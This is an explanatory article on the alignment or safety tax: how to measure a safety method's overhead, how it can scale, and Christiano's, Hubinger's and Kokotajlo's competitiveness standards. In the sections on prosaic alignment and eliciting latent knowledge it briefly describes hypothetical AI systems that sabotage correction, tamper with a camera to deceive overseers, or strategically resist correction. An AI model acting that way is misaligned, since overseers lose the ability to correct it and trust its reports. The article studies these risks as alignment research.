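# Constant-factor and growing overhead: how much a safety method may cost and still be competitive

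## What is a safety method's overhead, and in what ways can it grow?

The overhead of an AI safety method is the extra cost of building and running a system with that method, compared with an equally capable system without it. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, usually call this the alignment tax or the safety tax. The AI Alignment Forum's entry on the term, by markovial and Dakara, includes developer time, extra compute and lost performance in the tax, and describes two extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. With the maximum tax, aligning the system destroys all of its performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none. Most real methods fall between these extremes, and their overhead can change as systems get larger. A method that doubles the cost of a small model might add one per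 cent to the cost of a large one, or multiply it by a thousand.

### What it costs to train and run a model

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are very long lists of numbers (parameters, or weights) that turn an input into an output. Developers set these numbers by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). A computer runs the network on a small batch of examples, scores how wrong the outputs are, calculates which direction of change in each parameter would reduce the error, and moves each parameter slightly in that direction. It repeats this with further batches for a very large number of steps. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, and the task is to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one.

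Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token of text, so a model with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text needs roughly 9 × 10^25 FLOP. That is close to the amount used to train the largest recent systems. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarized by Inside Privacy, says the largest training runs likely passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025. In July 2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such figures, was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI also estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

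Running a trained model takes further compute after training. By the same rule of thumb, each token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so a thousand-token answer from the trillion-parameter model takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP, and 45 billion such answers use as much compute as the whole training run. Popular systems can produce roughly that many. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates developers' compute separately for research, training and inference (running a trained model).

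A safety method can add overhead to training, to running the model, or to both. If people must check thousands of training examples by hand, the method adds training overhead, but the finished model may cost no more to run. If a second model must check every answer before a user sees it, the method adds run-time overhead for as long as the system is in use. Run-time overhead matters more the more people use the system. Suppose training takes 10^26 FLOP and a lifetime of use takes 3 × 10^26. Doubling the training compute raises the total by a quarter, while doubling the run-time compute raises it by three quarters. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, made a related distinction. He judged "training competitiveness" by whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the training procedure without losing that lead, and assessed the resulting system's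 performance separately.

### The unaligned benchmark and the overhead ratio

A safety method's overhead is measured against a baseline. Christiano (2017), in *Scalable AI control*, a set of slides from his time at UC Berkeley, proposed one that much of the later discussion relies on. His baseline is a "benchmark AI", the most efficient system that can be built from the technical ingredients available at some moment, with no regard for safety. One such ingredient might be a good algorithm for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a reward signal). The researcher's job is to use the same ingredients to build an "aligned analog", which should be aligned and nearly as efficient as the benchmark, and should remain both as the ingredients improve.

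The slides include a few lines of code in which the safe agent imports the reinforcement-learning algorithm as a ready-made component. This design could meet the third goal because the safe agent would be a wrapper around whatever algorithm works best, so a better algorithm would improve both the benchmark and the safe agent. Each kind of AI has its own unaligned benchmark, and Christiano noted that each therefore poses a different alignment problem.

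Write C for the cost of the unaligned benchmark and S(C) for the cost of a safe system with the same capability. The overhead ratio is then

r(C) = S(C) / C

A ratio of 1 means that the safety method adds no compute, and a ratio of 2 means that it doubles the compute needed. The ratio can cover training compute, run-time compute or both together, as long as the numerator and denominator count the same thing.

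The words "same capability" matter here because many safety methods use little compute but leave the model slightly worse at something. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss of general performance after safety training, without mentioning compute. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) measures the tax by lost capability and by how complicated the method is to implement. Neither quantity fits into r(C) until someone works out how much compute it would take to make up for the loss.

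Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a way to do this in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. If the aligned model needs T per cent more inference compute to get back to the old performance, it carries a T per cent tax. Suppose the model has to write two answers every time and keep the better one. That is a tax of 100 per cent, or a run-time ratio of 2. Leike put the tax at 40 per cent for a model that needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks. (This holds if the four come on top of a first attempt; if the first attempt is one of the four, the figure is 30.)

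The same conversion works for training, where recovering a small loss of quality can take a proportionally much larger increase in compute. Suppose a model's error falls in proportion to C^-0.05, where C is training compute, a slow decline like those seen in language models. A safe model whose error is 1 per cent higher then needs 1.01^20, or about 1.22, times the compute to catch up.

Some safety methods lose performance that no amount of extra resources can recover. In an essay also called *Scalable AI control*, Christiano described a car that learns to drive by copying human drivers. Humans take hundreds of milliseconds to react to brake lights, so the car learns the same delay, and no improvement in the learning algorithm will make it drive much better than a person. Once the unaligned benchmark drives better than that, the ratio for the copying method is infinite.

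The overhead also depends on which capability we hold equal. OpenAI made InstructGPT by training its language model GPT-3 further, partly on human ratings, to follow instructions. Leike reported that the first version of InstructGPT did worse than plain GPT-3 on some question-answering and translation benchmarks, so the ratio was above 1 on those tasks. But human judges on average preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the plain GPT-3 with 175 billion. Measured by their preference, the aligned model did at least as well with less than a hundredth of the run-time compute, so its ratio was far below 1.

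### The shapes a cost can take

A single measurement of r gives the overhead at only one value of C. Alignment researchers differ over how strict to be, but they care at least as much about how r changes as C rises, and r can follow a few patterns.

Additive overhead is an extra cost of fixed size k, so that S(C) = C + k and r(C) = 1 + k/C. The ratio falls towards 1 as the system grows. Much of the engineering work behind InstructGPT had roughly this form. Leike guessed that the whole effort came to between 5 and 20 per cent of GPT-3's development cost, and thought that a model ten times larger or smaller would have needed about the same work. If the figure was 10 per cent, the same effort would add 0.1 per cent to the cost of a model a hundred times as expensive as GPT-3. But Leike noted that richer projects justify bigger alignment teams, and that at some level of capability the old techniques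 stop working and new ones have to be developed.

Sublinear overhead grows with the system, but more slowly than the total. If the overhead is k·C^p with p below 1, then r(C) = 1 + k·C^(p−1), which again falls towards 1 as C grows. Constant-factor overhead grows at about the same rate as the total, and r(C) stays at or below some fixed number at every scale. Strictly, additive and sublinear overhead also meet that condition, since their ratios never rise, and so does a ratio that climbs from 2 to 3 and then levels off.

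Overhead is growing if the ratio eventually exceeds every fixed number as C increases. The ratio may grow with the logarithm of C, with a power of C, or exponentially in C.

Theorists write these shapes in big-O notation, where "S(C) is O(C)" means that, once C is large enough, S(C) stays below some fixed multiple of C. The notation leaves out how large the multiple is, so a safe system is O(C) whether it uses twice the benchmark's resources or a trillion times as much.

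The table shows each shape from C = 10^26 to C = 10^30 FLOP. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, it would take a little under six years to cross that range. The additive overhead is 10^24 FLOP. Every other row starts at a ratio of 2, so those rows differ only in shape. In the formulas, x is C / 10^26.

| Shape | r(C) | 10^26 | 10^27 | 10^28 | 10^29 | 10^30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
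| Additive | 1 + 0.01/x | 1.01 | 1.001 | 1.0001 | 1.00001 | 1.000001 |
| Sublinear | 1 + x^-0.5 | 2 | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Constant factor | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Growing, logarithm | log10(C) / 13 | 2 | 2.08 | 2.15 | 2.23 | 2.31 |
| Growing, power 0.1 | 2·x^0.1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Growing, power 0.5 | 2·x^0.5 | 2 | 6.3 | 20 | 63 | 200 |
| Growing, proportional to C | 2·x | 2 | 20 | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 |

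In the bottom row, the ratio is proportional to C, so the safe system's compute rises with the square of the benchmark's compute. An exponential ratio would grow too large to fit in the table. A ratio of 2^x also starts at 2, but it reaches 1,024 at 10^27 FLOP and has 31 digits at 10^28.

Growing overheads differ widely in size. Logarithmic overhead doesn't meet the definition of constant-factor overhead, but its ratio doesn't reach 4 until C is 10^52 FLOP, which is more compute than any developer will use in the foreseeable future. The power of 0.1 in the table gives a lower overhead than a constant factor of 100 until C passes about 10^43 FLOP. The shape of the curve determines which overhead is lower in the limit, but before that, the starting value and steepness matter just as much.

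### Constant with respect to what?

The table measures size by training compute, and using a different measure can change how a method is judged. Christiano made a similar point in *Scalable AI control*. He argued that a control technique scales with respect to a particular kind of progress, such as faster computers, better optimisation or richer classes of model, and denied that AI advances along a single scale of capability.

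Whether a safety method's overhead grows with model size depends on what it is measured against. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), a single-author preprint, models the effort needed to hold a fixed safety target as a·N^α, where N measures the size of the model. If the budget grows as N^β, the effort takes up a rising share of it when α is above β, so the threshold is 1 for a budget proportional to N. Suppose N is the number of parameters and a method's compute grows as N^1.5. When the model becomes a hundred times larger, the method uses ten times as much compute per parameter. But developers who use compute efficiently enlarge the training text in step with the model, so training compute grows roughly as N^2, and the method's share of it falls to a tenth of what it was. If the method has to do that work at run time, where ordinary compute per token grows only as N, its overhead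 ratio grows without limit.

Canale also reanalysed public data on classifiers that other researchers had built from Pythia, a family of open language models in many sizes, and trained to resist adversarial inputs. The compute needed to reduce the attackers' success rate below 10 per cent grew with model size N as N^0.60, with a 95 per cent interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times larger needed about four times the defensive compute. Pretraining compute grew faster, so the overhead was sublinear, but this result covers only one risk, one family of models and one target.

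The target of 10 per cent at every size is also a choice. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in a thousand uses, a tester needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, and for once in a million about 3 million. The number of trials does not depend on the size of the model, so testing to a fixed standard of reliability adds a constant number of runs. But people may well want more capable systems to fail less often, because they trust them with more. If the tolerated failure rate must fall tenfold with each generation, the number of trials rises tenfold too, and testing becomes a growing overhead.

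Overhead can also grow with the length of the task. If an overseer checks each step of a plan once, and each check takes as much work as the step, the total work doubles, however long the plan is. If the overseer must compare each step with all the steps before it, the ratio of checking work to the plan's own work grows in proportion to the plan's length. If the overseer must examine every way the plan could branch, with two options at each step, the checking work doubles with every step added, and a plan of 50 steps has about 10^15 branches.

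In theoretical proposals, overhead often depends on another quantity, the description length of a model, which is the number of bits needed to write it down. A learner that considers every model of up to K bits has to run on the order of 2^K models. For fixed K, this number stays constant however long the learner runs and however much data it sees, but adding ten bits to K multiplies it by 1,024. A theorem can therefore correctly show that a method's overhead is a constant factor even when that factor is large enough to make the method useless, as with the factor of 2^100 that came up in the debate over one provably cautious learner.

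Some experimental methods also have large overheads. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models in which most weights are zero, so that people could trace how a model reaches its output. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. On simple programming tasks, the parts of the network that performed the task were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar quality. However, the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times more compute than ordinary models of comparable capability, both in training and at run time. Gao and colleagues thought this overhead could be reduced, but doubted that such networks would ever come near the efficiency of ordinary ones. The range does not show how the overhead changes with model size. Keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of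 millions of nonzero weights also remained a challenge, and a later survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), lists both this difficulty and the heavy compute requirements.

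## How strict a standard have alignment researchers set?

The best-known standard for the overhead of an alignment method comes from Christiano. It rules out even a constant-factor overhead, so a method with an overhead of one per cent on systems of every size would fail it. Christiano worded the standard in several ways, and the wordings allow different kinds of overhead.

### From a fixed extra cost to a shrinking share

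In *AI control on the cheap*, an early essay on the website Arbital, Christiano described his aim as "modest additive overhead". He wanted this overhead not to depend on the complexity of the problem or the capability of the AI. In the notation used earlier, this means S(C) = C + k, where k is small.

Christiano illustrated the idea with an agent that takes whichever actions its human overseer would rate most highly. The overseer might spend hours, and put hundreds of questions to AI assistants, to rate a decision the agent made in a minute. But the overseer does this only to produce training data, so it adds no overhead when the agent runs. Christiano argued that the amount of data needed depends on how hard it is to learn what people approve of, not on how hard the task is. If so, k could stay the same as tasks get harder. He called the argument informal and thought success far from certain.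 A more capable agent can also do more things that people care about and find hard to judge, which could make k rise with capability.

In the slides from January 2017, Christiano used a looser wording, asking for an aligned system "nearly as efficient" as the benchmark without giving a number for "nearly". A constant overhead of two per cent would plausibly qualify. It would not count as additive overhead, because two per cent of a growing total is a growing amount.

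Christiano gave up the goal of a fixed amount of extra work in an online exchange with Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long taken part in debates about alignment. Dai expected an AI aligned with complex human values to be more complex than an unaligned one, and so to cost more to design, code, maintain and secure. Christiano replied that he hoped for a sublinear amount of extra work, not for none. But he also said he was looking for a way to turn arbitrary AI systems into aligned ones with O(1) work, meaning work that never exceeds some fixed amount. Dai asked which variable the O(1) referred to. If it meant that one transformation could align any AI with the same small effort, however much work had gone into building that AI, he thought it obvious that no such transformation existed.

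Christiano then restated the aim in terms of research programmes, such as one that searches for better model classes and optimisation algorithms and runs them on larger and larger hardware. He wanted a recipe that uses a programme's intermediate products (its hardware, model classes and algorithms) to make a benign AI, meaning one that isn't actively working towards something bad. This AI should be competitive with whatever the programme produces. Ideally the extra effort would be sublinear in the effort spent on the programme, and he conceded that "O(1) was too strong".

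If alignment effort grows with the square root of total effort, a project of 10,000 person-years needs 100 person-years of alignment work, and a project of a million needs 1,000. The alignment work grows tenfold, which an O(1) bound would rule out, but its share of the total falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

Dai also pointed out that even if two research programmes each had a recipe, somebody might combine their products into a more efficient AI that neither recipe could align. He suggested that the whole world would have to count as one research programme. Christiano's plan was to get technique A working, then technique B, then the two together, starting with the combinations that developers seemed most likely to use. He expected that solutions for A and B would often cover the combination as well. If every pair needed its own fix, the alignment work would grow with the square of the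 number of techniques, since ten techniques make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Christiano gave the plan little chance without new abstractions, and he did not expect to find a recipe for every programme. He thought that a proof that some programme could not be aligned with little overhead would help to persuade people to treat it with care.

In February 2017 he published the now best-known wording. He would consider an alignment strategy a success if the fraction of resources spent on alignment research and run-time overhead decreases as AI systems become more powerful, "converging towards 0". With an overhead ratio of r, safety takes up 1 − 1/r of the total resources. That share goes to zero only if r goes to 1, so the standard requires sublinear overhead. A ratio that stays at 1.01 fails because the share stays at about one per cent.

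The standard is strict about overhead in the long run but sets no limit on it at the start. A method that needs 1,000 times the ordinary compute today passes if its overhead per unit of ordinary compute falls with the square root of scale. It would still need twice the ordinary compute after compute had grown a millionfold, which takes more than eight years at fivefold growth a year. The method with the permanent one per cent overhead fails, although it would use less compute than the first method for about 14 years.

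Beyond compute, Christiano's definition of competitiveness requires that a method need no extra engineering for each domain and not force developers to avoid particular techniques. He also wanted methods to be secure and scalable. A secure method works even if circumstances are as unfavourable as an adversary could make them. A scalable method works just as well when the underlying learning becomes much more powerful. A hand-written reward function could add little overhead at every model size and still not be scalable, since a sufficiently sophisticated agent would exploit its imperfections. Christiano called these requirements very demanding. If they turned out to be impossible, he wanted researchers to find out why before settling for less.

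### Competitive in what respect, and for how long?

Other researchers have set standards that don't mention the long run. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger counts a proposal as competitive in training if a team that is ahead could use it and keep some of its lead. It is competitive in performance if the finished system can do the jobs people want advanced AI for.

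How much overhead a lead can offset depends on how fast compute is growing. If the training budgets of the safe team and its rivals both grow fivefold a year, a ratio of 2 delays the safe team by about five months, a ratio of 5 by a year, and a ratio of 10 by about 17 months. A constant ratio causes a constant delay. If the ratio instead grows as 2·x^0.1, where x is the growth in the benchmark's compute, the delay starts at five months and gets about five weeks longer with each year of progress. A team with a one-year lead could use that method for more than five years before it fell behind, but a constant ratio of 10 would put it behind from the start. A method with a growing overhead can therefore meet Hubinger's standard even when one with a constant overhead does not.

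A method can train efficiently and still perform too poorly to compete. In imitative amplification, a person answers questions with a model's help, the model learns to imitate the answers, and the process repeats with the improved model. Hubinger thought this would probably train efficiently for highly cognitive work such as general decision-making, though not for fine motor control. But he thought its performance might be limited, because some hard problems may need flashes of insight that people cannot reproduce by breaking a question into smaller ones. If so, more compute would not let the method solve those problems, and its overhead ratio on them would be infinite.

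Kokotajlo (2020) added time as a criterion in *Three kinds of competitiveness*. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it is about as cheap to build or run, and date-competitive if its developers can finish it about as soon. The overhead ratio can cover performance and cost, but not delays caused by unfinished research.

Which kind of competitiveness matters depends on how the competition goes. Kokotajlo imagined a case in which AI systems above some level of ability improve very rapidly and give their owners a decisive advantage. A project whose system was twice as capable at half the price would still lose if it took 100 days longer. In another of his scenarios, AI systems come to dominate the economy over several decades. Small differences in cost and performance have time to add up, and the date a system is ready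 hardly matters. In a third, factions struggle for a decade, the most capable AI advisers win, and their price matters little.

A growing overhead is a much bigger problem in the slow economic scenario than in the rapid one, where the only overhead that matters is the one at the ability level that triggers rapid improvement. Kokotajlo judged iterated amplification, the family that includes imitative amplification, to be weak on cost and performance but decent on date. He thought it might still work in the rapid scenario, because the first project to reach that level could probably attract enough investment to pay the extra cost. But he also worried that some unaligned systems would always gain an edge by cutting corners that aligned systems would not. He argued that a small edge would matter only where competition on cost and performance is extremely intense. Under such competition, even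 a small constant overhead could be too much.

The table compares these standards. The assumptions are a one-year lead and fivefold growth in compute in the row on training competitiveness, and a win for the first system to arrive in the row on date competitiveness.

| Standard | What the overhead ratio must do | A method that passes | A method that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest additive overhead | Equal 1 + k/C, with k small | An extra 10^24 FLOP at every size | An extra cost that grows with the square root of C |
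| Nearly as efficient | Stay close to 1 | A permanent 2 per cent surcharge | A permanent doubling |
| Shrinking share | Fall towards 1 | A ratio that starts at 1,000 and falls towards 1 | A permanent 1 per cent surcharge |
| Constant factor | Stay at or below some fixed number | A permanent ratio of 1,000 | A ratio that grows with the logarithm of C |
| Training competitiveness | Leave the team some of its lead | A growing ratio that is still below 5 | A permanent ratio of 10 |
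| Date competitiveness | Nothing | An expensive system that is ready on time | A half-price system that is 100 days late |

### The standard in use

Kokotajlo also argued that the demand for competitiveness creates a dilemma for prosaic alignment, the attempt to align AI systems built with current techniques. Developers could train a system from the start with a safety scheme such as iterated amplification or debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. But the most powerful systems will probably need the newest algorithms, architectures, objectives and training environments. The safety scheme would replace some of these, so the system would probably be uncompetitive. Alternatively, developers could train the system as usual and apply the scheme afterwards. This might add little overhead, but by then the system might have goals of its own and sabotage the correction.

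Rohin Shah, who summarised the dilemma in his alignment research newsletter, pointed to a way out suggested in the comments, which was to train the system and the safety scheme together. While the main model learns its task, an attached question-answering system learns to report what the model has learned. Shah thought it reasonably likely that this would take only fractionally more resources, since the question-answerer would need only what the main model had already learned. He added that the extra resources needed could also turn out to be huge, and that nobody could yet predict which.

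Kokotajlo was more sceptical. He doubted that developers could take the process that produced AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, mix in tasks from a completely different domain and expect it to work. He added that if they could not, training on those tasks afterwards would fail for the same reason, and prosaic alignment would be uncompetitive either way. Shah guessed that even unrelated tasks would slow training by less than a factor of ten. He argued that questions about StarCraft strategy would draw on the same concepts as playing the game, and noted that adding related tasks often improves performance. On that view, the ratio for joint training could be close to 1, or even below it. They disagreed about measurable quantities, but neither had measurements for a system of this kind.

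Christiano's later research method made the demand harder to meet. He starts with an unaligned benchmark and a proposal for aligning it, then looks for any plausible story in which the proposal produces a system that is uncompetitive, or one that strategically deceives people and resists correction. A single story is enough to reject the proposal, and he treats a story as plausible until something rules it out. Suppose there are ten plausible ways neural networks might work inside, and a method has a ratio of 1.1 in nine of them and a growing ratio in the tenth. A company choosing a method to use next year might well accept it, but Christiano would keep looking for one without that flaw.

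The best-known product of this method is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A part called the predictor takes in camera footage and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI then picks actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions might tamper with the camera, so the footage shows a diamond that is no longer there. In that case the predictor has information that the people watching lack. A second part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in place.

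Training a reporter to answer honestly is difficult because people can check its answers only in simple cases. In those cases, a reporter that translates what the predictor knows gives the same answers as one that works out what a person watching the footage would believe. The two differ once the AI can fool the person. Christiano and colleagues looked for a solution with a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" describes a case where it fails. The strategy "is not allowed to fail" in any possible case, however unlikely.

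A reply in the forum discussion of this work gave a rough figure for the overhead. Developers would train the predictor exactly as they would train the unaligned benchmark, and add the reporter. The writer hoped that training the reporter would cost perhaps 10 per cent as much as training the predictor, in which case doubling the reporter's cost would raise the overhead only from 10 to 20 per cent. Changing how the predictor learns could reduce competitiveness far more. One proposal, for example, would have made the predictor use concepts that people understand. The most efficient way to predict the world might use concepts quite unlike human ones, and a developer who ruled these out could end up with a worse predictor than a rival who allowed them.

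If the reporter took 10 per cent as much compute to train as the predictor at every scale, the ratio for training would be 1.1. This constant factor fails the standard of February 2017, under which the reporter's share would have to keep falling as predictors grew. The reply was an informal hope that didn't specify a scale, so it is unclear whether its writer had a constant or a falling share in mind. But the writer treated a rise from 10 to 20 per cent as a modest loss, and in practice the requirement seems to have been that the ratio stay close to 1.

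Some of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) later work sets a similar target for a different problem, estimating a neural network's average output from its weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a principle that, for any architecture and degree of precision, some such estimate performs at least as well as sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs. The baseline here is therefore sampling rather than an unaligned AI.

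Relaxing the limit on overhead would not have solved the reporter problem. In the same forum discussion, somebody asked for a strategy that worked with any amount of overhead, even an amount that grew with the AI's capability. The respondent offered one for people who could accept a less capable system, which was to train the model to predict what humans would predict instead of what would happen. For systems with superhuman abilities, the respondent knew of no solution whose only flaw was its overhead, and guessed that anyone who found one would be most of the way to solving the whole problem.

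## Why is a growing overhead treated as disqualifying?

Christiano gave two reasons for rejecting safety methods with a growing overhead: competition will eventually push developers to drop them, and researchers are bad at predicting how large an uncompetitive method's overhead will be. Both arguments have critics, and some growing overheads would stay below a large constant overhead for decades.

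### The race argument

The argument about competition starts from the fact that AI systems keep getting larger, but training compute may not keep growing fivefold a year. Part of that growth has come from longer training runs, whose length has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Longest training run*. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and developers are on course to reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold growth would fall to about 3.6-fold, unless developers added chips faster to compensate. The leading developers have also been increasing their compute faster than the world as a whole. Within a few years, their growth may depend more directly on total chip production, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing power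 of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year.

If systems keep growing, however slowly, a growing ratio will by definition pass any fixed limit developers are willing to accept. But the definition doesn't specify how large the systems must be when that happens, which could be the size of next year's models or a size that nobody will ever build.

Beyond that limit, a developer who skips the safety method gets a much stronger system for the same money. If the method needs 10 times the compute, a developer who uses it and trains with 10^27 FLOP gets a system no more capable than an unaligned one trained with 10^26. In his January 2017 slides, Christiano wrote that without an efficient aligned system there is an incentive to "skimp" on alignment. The next month he added that the most efficient systems would then come, by default, from whoever accepts the largest risk of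 catastrophe, or perhaps from people who want unaligned AI.

Governments or developers could prevent this by agreeing on rules. Christiano thought such rules were already hard to enforce within one country and harder between countries, because a country that held back its own AI industry would risk being overtaken. He expected society to accept some loss of efficiency for safety, but he argued that coordination gets harder as the loss gets bigger, so a growing overhead makes it harder with every generation of systems.

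A constant overhead also rewards people who break the rules, but only a growing one makes enforcement steadily harder. At a ratio of r, someone who skips the safety method can match the best law-abiding system with 1/r of its compute. If the ratio is 2, the rule-breaker needs half the compute of the largest project in the world, which few organisations could afford or hide. If the ratio is 1,000 and the largest safe system took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the rule-breaker needs 5 × 10^23, which is less than twice what GPT-3 took in 2020 and within reach of many organisations. Inspectors enforcing a constant overhead can keep watching projects above a fixed fraction of the largest one's compute, but that fraction has to keep shrinking if the overhead grows.

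*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* presents a formal model of an AI race in which identical competitors divide their spending between safety and performance. When compute gets cheaper, they become safer only if an equal increase in spending on both raises safety relative to performance. Under a growing overhead, safety needs a rising share of compute as performance improves, so that condition fails and making compute more expensive is likely to improve safety. Cheaper compute could therefore make the competitors less safe even if none of them became more reckless. Because the model assumes identical competitors, the result might not hold in a race with one clear leader.

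The race argument assumes that developers will skip safety when doing so gives them a large enough advantage. Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, points out that most developers also have their own reasons to avoid losing control of an AI. Better information about the risk, or safety techniques shared by others, could make an incautious developer more careful. He therefore distinguishes two standards. "Fully competitive safety" would let a careful developer keep pace with even extremely incautious ones, up to the most powerful systems possible. Carlsmith thinks it is enough to meet the weaker standard, "adequately competitive safety," which only requires an overhead small enough that nobody loses control, given the competitors who actually exist.

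This objection is strongest when the overhead is small. A developer who fears a catastrophe may well give up half its compute to avoid one, but it is less likely to give up 99.9 per cent, particularly if its rivals might cause the catastrophe anyway.

Developers might also avoid paying the full overhead on everything an AI does. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated?* suggests reserving expensive, specially vetted AI agents for the less than 1 per cent of tasks that could lead to catastrophe. If these agents cost 100 times as much as ordinary ones and do 0.1 per cent of the work, they add only about 10 per cent to the total cost. This also delays the effects of a growing overhead. Suppose the vetted agents start at twice the ordinary cost, and that ratio grows with the square root of compute. If they still do 0.1 per cent of the work, the overhead doubles the total cost only when the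 ratio reaches about 1,000. By then compute has grown 250,000-fold, which takes nearly eight years at fivefold growth a year.

This works only if the dangerous share of tasks stays small, and that share may well rise as people trust AI systems with more important jobs. Developers would also have to recognise the dangerous tasks in advance. This mainly reduces run-time overhead, because if a safety method changes how the whole model learns, developers cannot apply it to only a thousandth of the training run.

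### How long a growing ratio takes to matter

Compare two safety methods. Method A costs 100 times as much as the unaligned benchmark at every scale. Method B costs twice as much today, and its ratio grows as compute to the power 0.1. If x is the factor by which compute has grown since today, B's ratio is 2·x^0.1, and B becomes more expensive than A when

2·x^0.1 > 100, so x > 50^10 ≈ 10^17

At fivefold growth a year, that takes about 24 years. A benchmark that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^43 by then. At 10^12 operations per joule, roughly the efficiency of current AI chips, a run of that size would use the entire output of the Sun for about seven hours. Until then A needs more compute than B, even though A has a constant-factor overhead.

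If B's ratio instead grows as compute to the power 0.5, it overtakes A's once compute has grown 50^2 = 2,500-fold, which takes under five years.

If a ratio grows as compute to the power p, and compute grows by a factor of g each year, the ratio takes ln(R/r₀) / (p · ln g) years to rise from r₀ to R. The table gives the time for a ratio to rise from 2 to 100. Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent interval of fourfold to sixfold for the yearly growth in training compute since 2020. The last column uses the growth rate of chip sales.

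| Power p | 6-fold a year | 5-fold a year | 4-fold a year | 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 44 years | 49 years | 56 years | 85 years |
| 0.1 | 22 years | 24 years | 28 years | 43 years |
| 0.25 | 8.7 years | 9.7 years | 11 years | 17 years |
| 0.5 | 4.4 years | 4.9 years | 5.6 years | 8.5 years |
| 1 | 2.2 years | 2.4 years | 2.8 years | 4.3 years |

The uncertainty about compute growth matters less than the power. Raising growth from fourfold to sixfold shortens the wait by less than a quarter, while doubling the power halves the wait.

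B can become unaffordable long before it becomes more expensive than A. With fivefold annual growth and a power of 0.1, B costs 10 times as much as the benchmark after ten years and 50 times as much after twenty. With a power of 0.5, it costs 10 times as much after two years and 6,250 times as much after ten. If developers refuse to pay more than ten times the benchmark's cost, they will never use A, but they could use the slow-growing version of B for a decade. A rule that accepts every constant factor and rejects every growing one would still select A over B.

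Logarithmic overhead grows even more slowly. In *We Believe A Lot, But Can Prove Little*, the computer scientist Richard Lipton (2011) recalled that his colleague Stan Eisenstat, who worked on practical numerical computing, liked to tell him that log n is bounded and that log log n is 1. Both statements are false, but they were a fair reply to a theorist excited about improving an algorithm by a factor of log n. A reader objected that log n is already a nuisance for data in the gigabyte range, where n log n steps are 30 times as many as n steps.

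The reader's factor of 30 is a large overhead today, but Eisenstat's joke is about how little such a factor changes. Suppose a safety method's ratio equaled the base-2 logarithm of the benchmark's compute. The ratio would be 86 at 10^26 FLOP and 100 at 10^30. Developers would probably reject this method because it already needs 86 times the benchmark's compute, and the rise to 100 would hardly affect their decision.

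### Algorithms that win only in the limit

Computer scientists have long known of algorithms that have wonderful asymptotic behaviour but that nobody ever uses to compute anything. Lipton (2010), in *Galactic Algorithms*, called these galactic algorithms, a name his colleague Ken Regan thought up. One of Lipton's examples comes from Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour's work on graphs (networks of points and links), which yields fast algorithms for recognising certain kinds of graph, but with enormous constants. The computer scientist David Johnson said that for any graph that fits into the known universe, he would rather have a running time of |V|^70, where |V| is the number of points, than a constant running time if the constant was one of Robertson and Seymour's.

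Sorting is a milder case. In 1983 Miklós Ajtai, János Komlós and Endre Szemerédi designed a network that sorts n items with on the order of n log n comparisons. An older design by Ken Batcher needs on the order of n (log n)^2, so its overhead relative to the newer one grows with log n. Donald Knuth nevertheless concluded in 1998 that Batcher's design was much better, unless n exceeded the memory of all the computers on Earth.

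A recent example comes from the problem of finding the shortest route from one point in a network to all the others. On networks with few links per point, Dijkstra's algorithm, published in 1959, takes time proportional to n log n. In 2025 Duan and colleagues found an algorithm that takes time proportional to n (log n)^(2/3). Dijkstra's algorithm has a growing overhead relative to the new one, because the ratio of their running times rises as the cube root of log n.

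Castro, Clementino and de Freitas (2025), in *Implementation and Experimental Analysis of the Duan et al. (2025) Algorithm*, programmed the new algorithm and Dijkstra's and compared them on random networks, grids and US road maps. Dijkstra's algorithm was three to four times faster. On the largest random networks, with about 34 million points, Dijkstra's took 22 seconds and the new algorithm took 84. Castro and colleagues estimated that their strict version of the new algorithm would become faster only on networks with far more than 10^67 points. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) presents a newer randomised algorithm for networks whose links run both ways.

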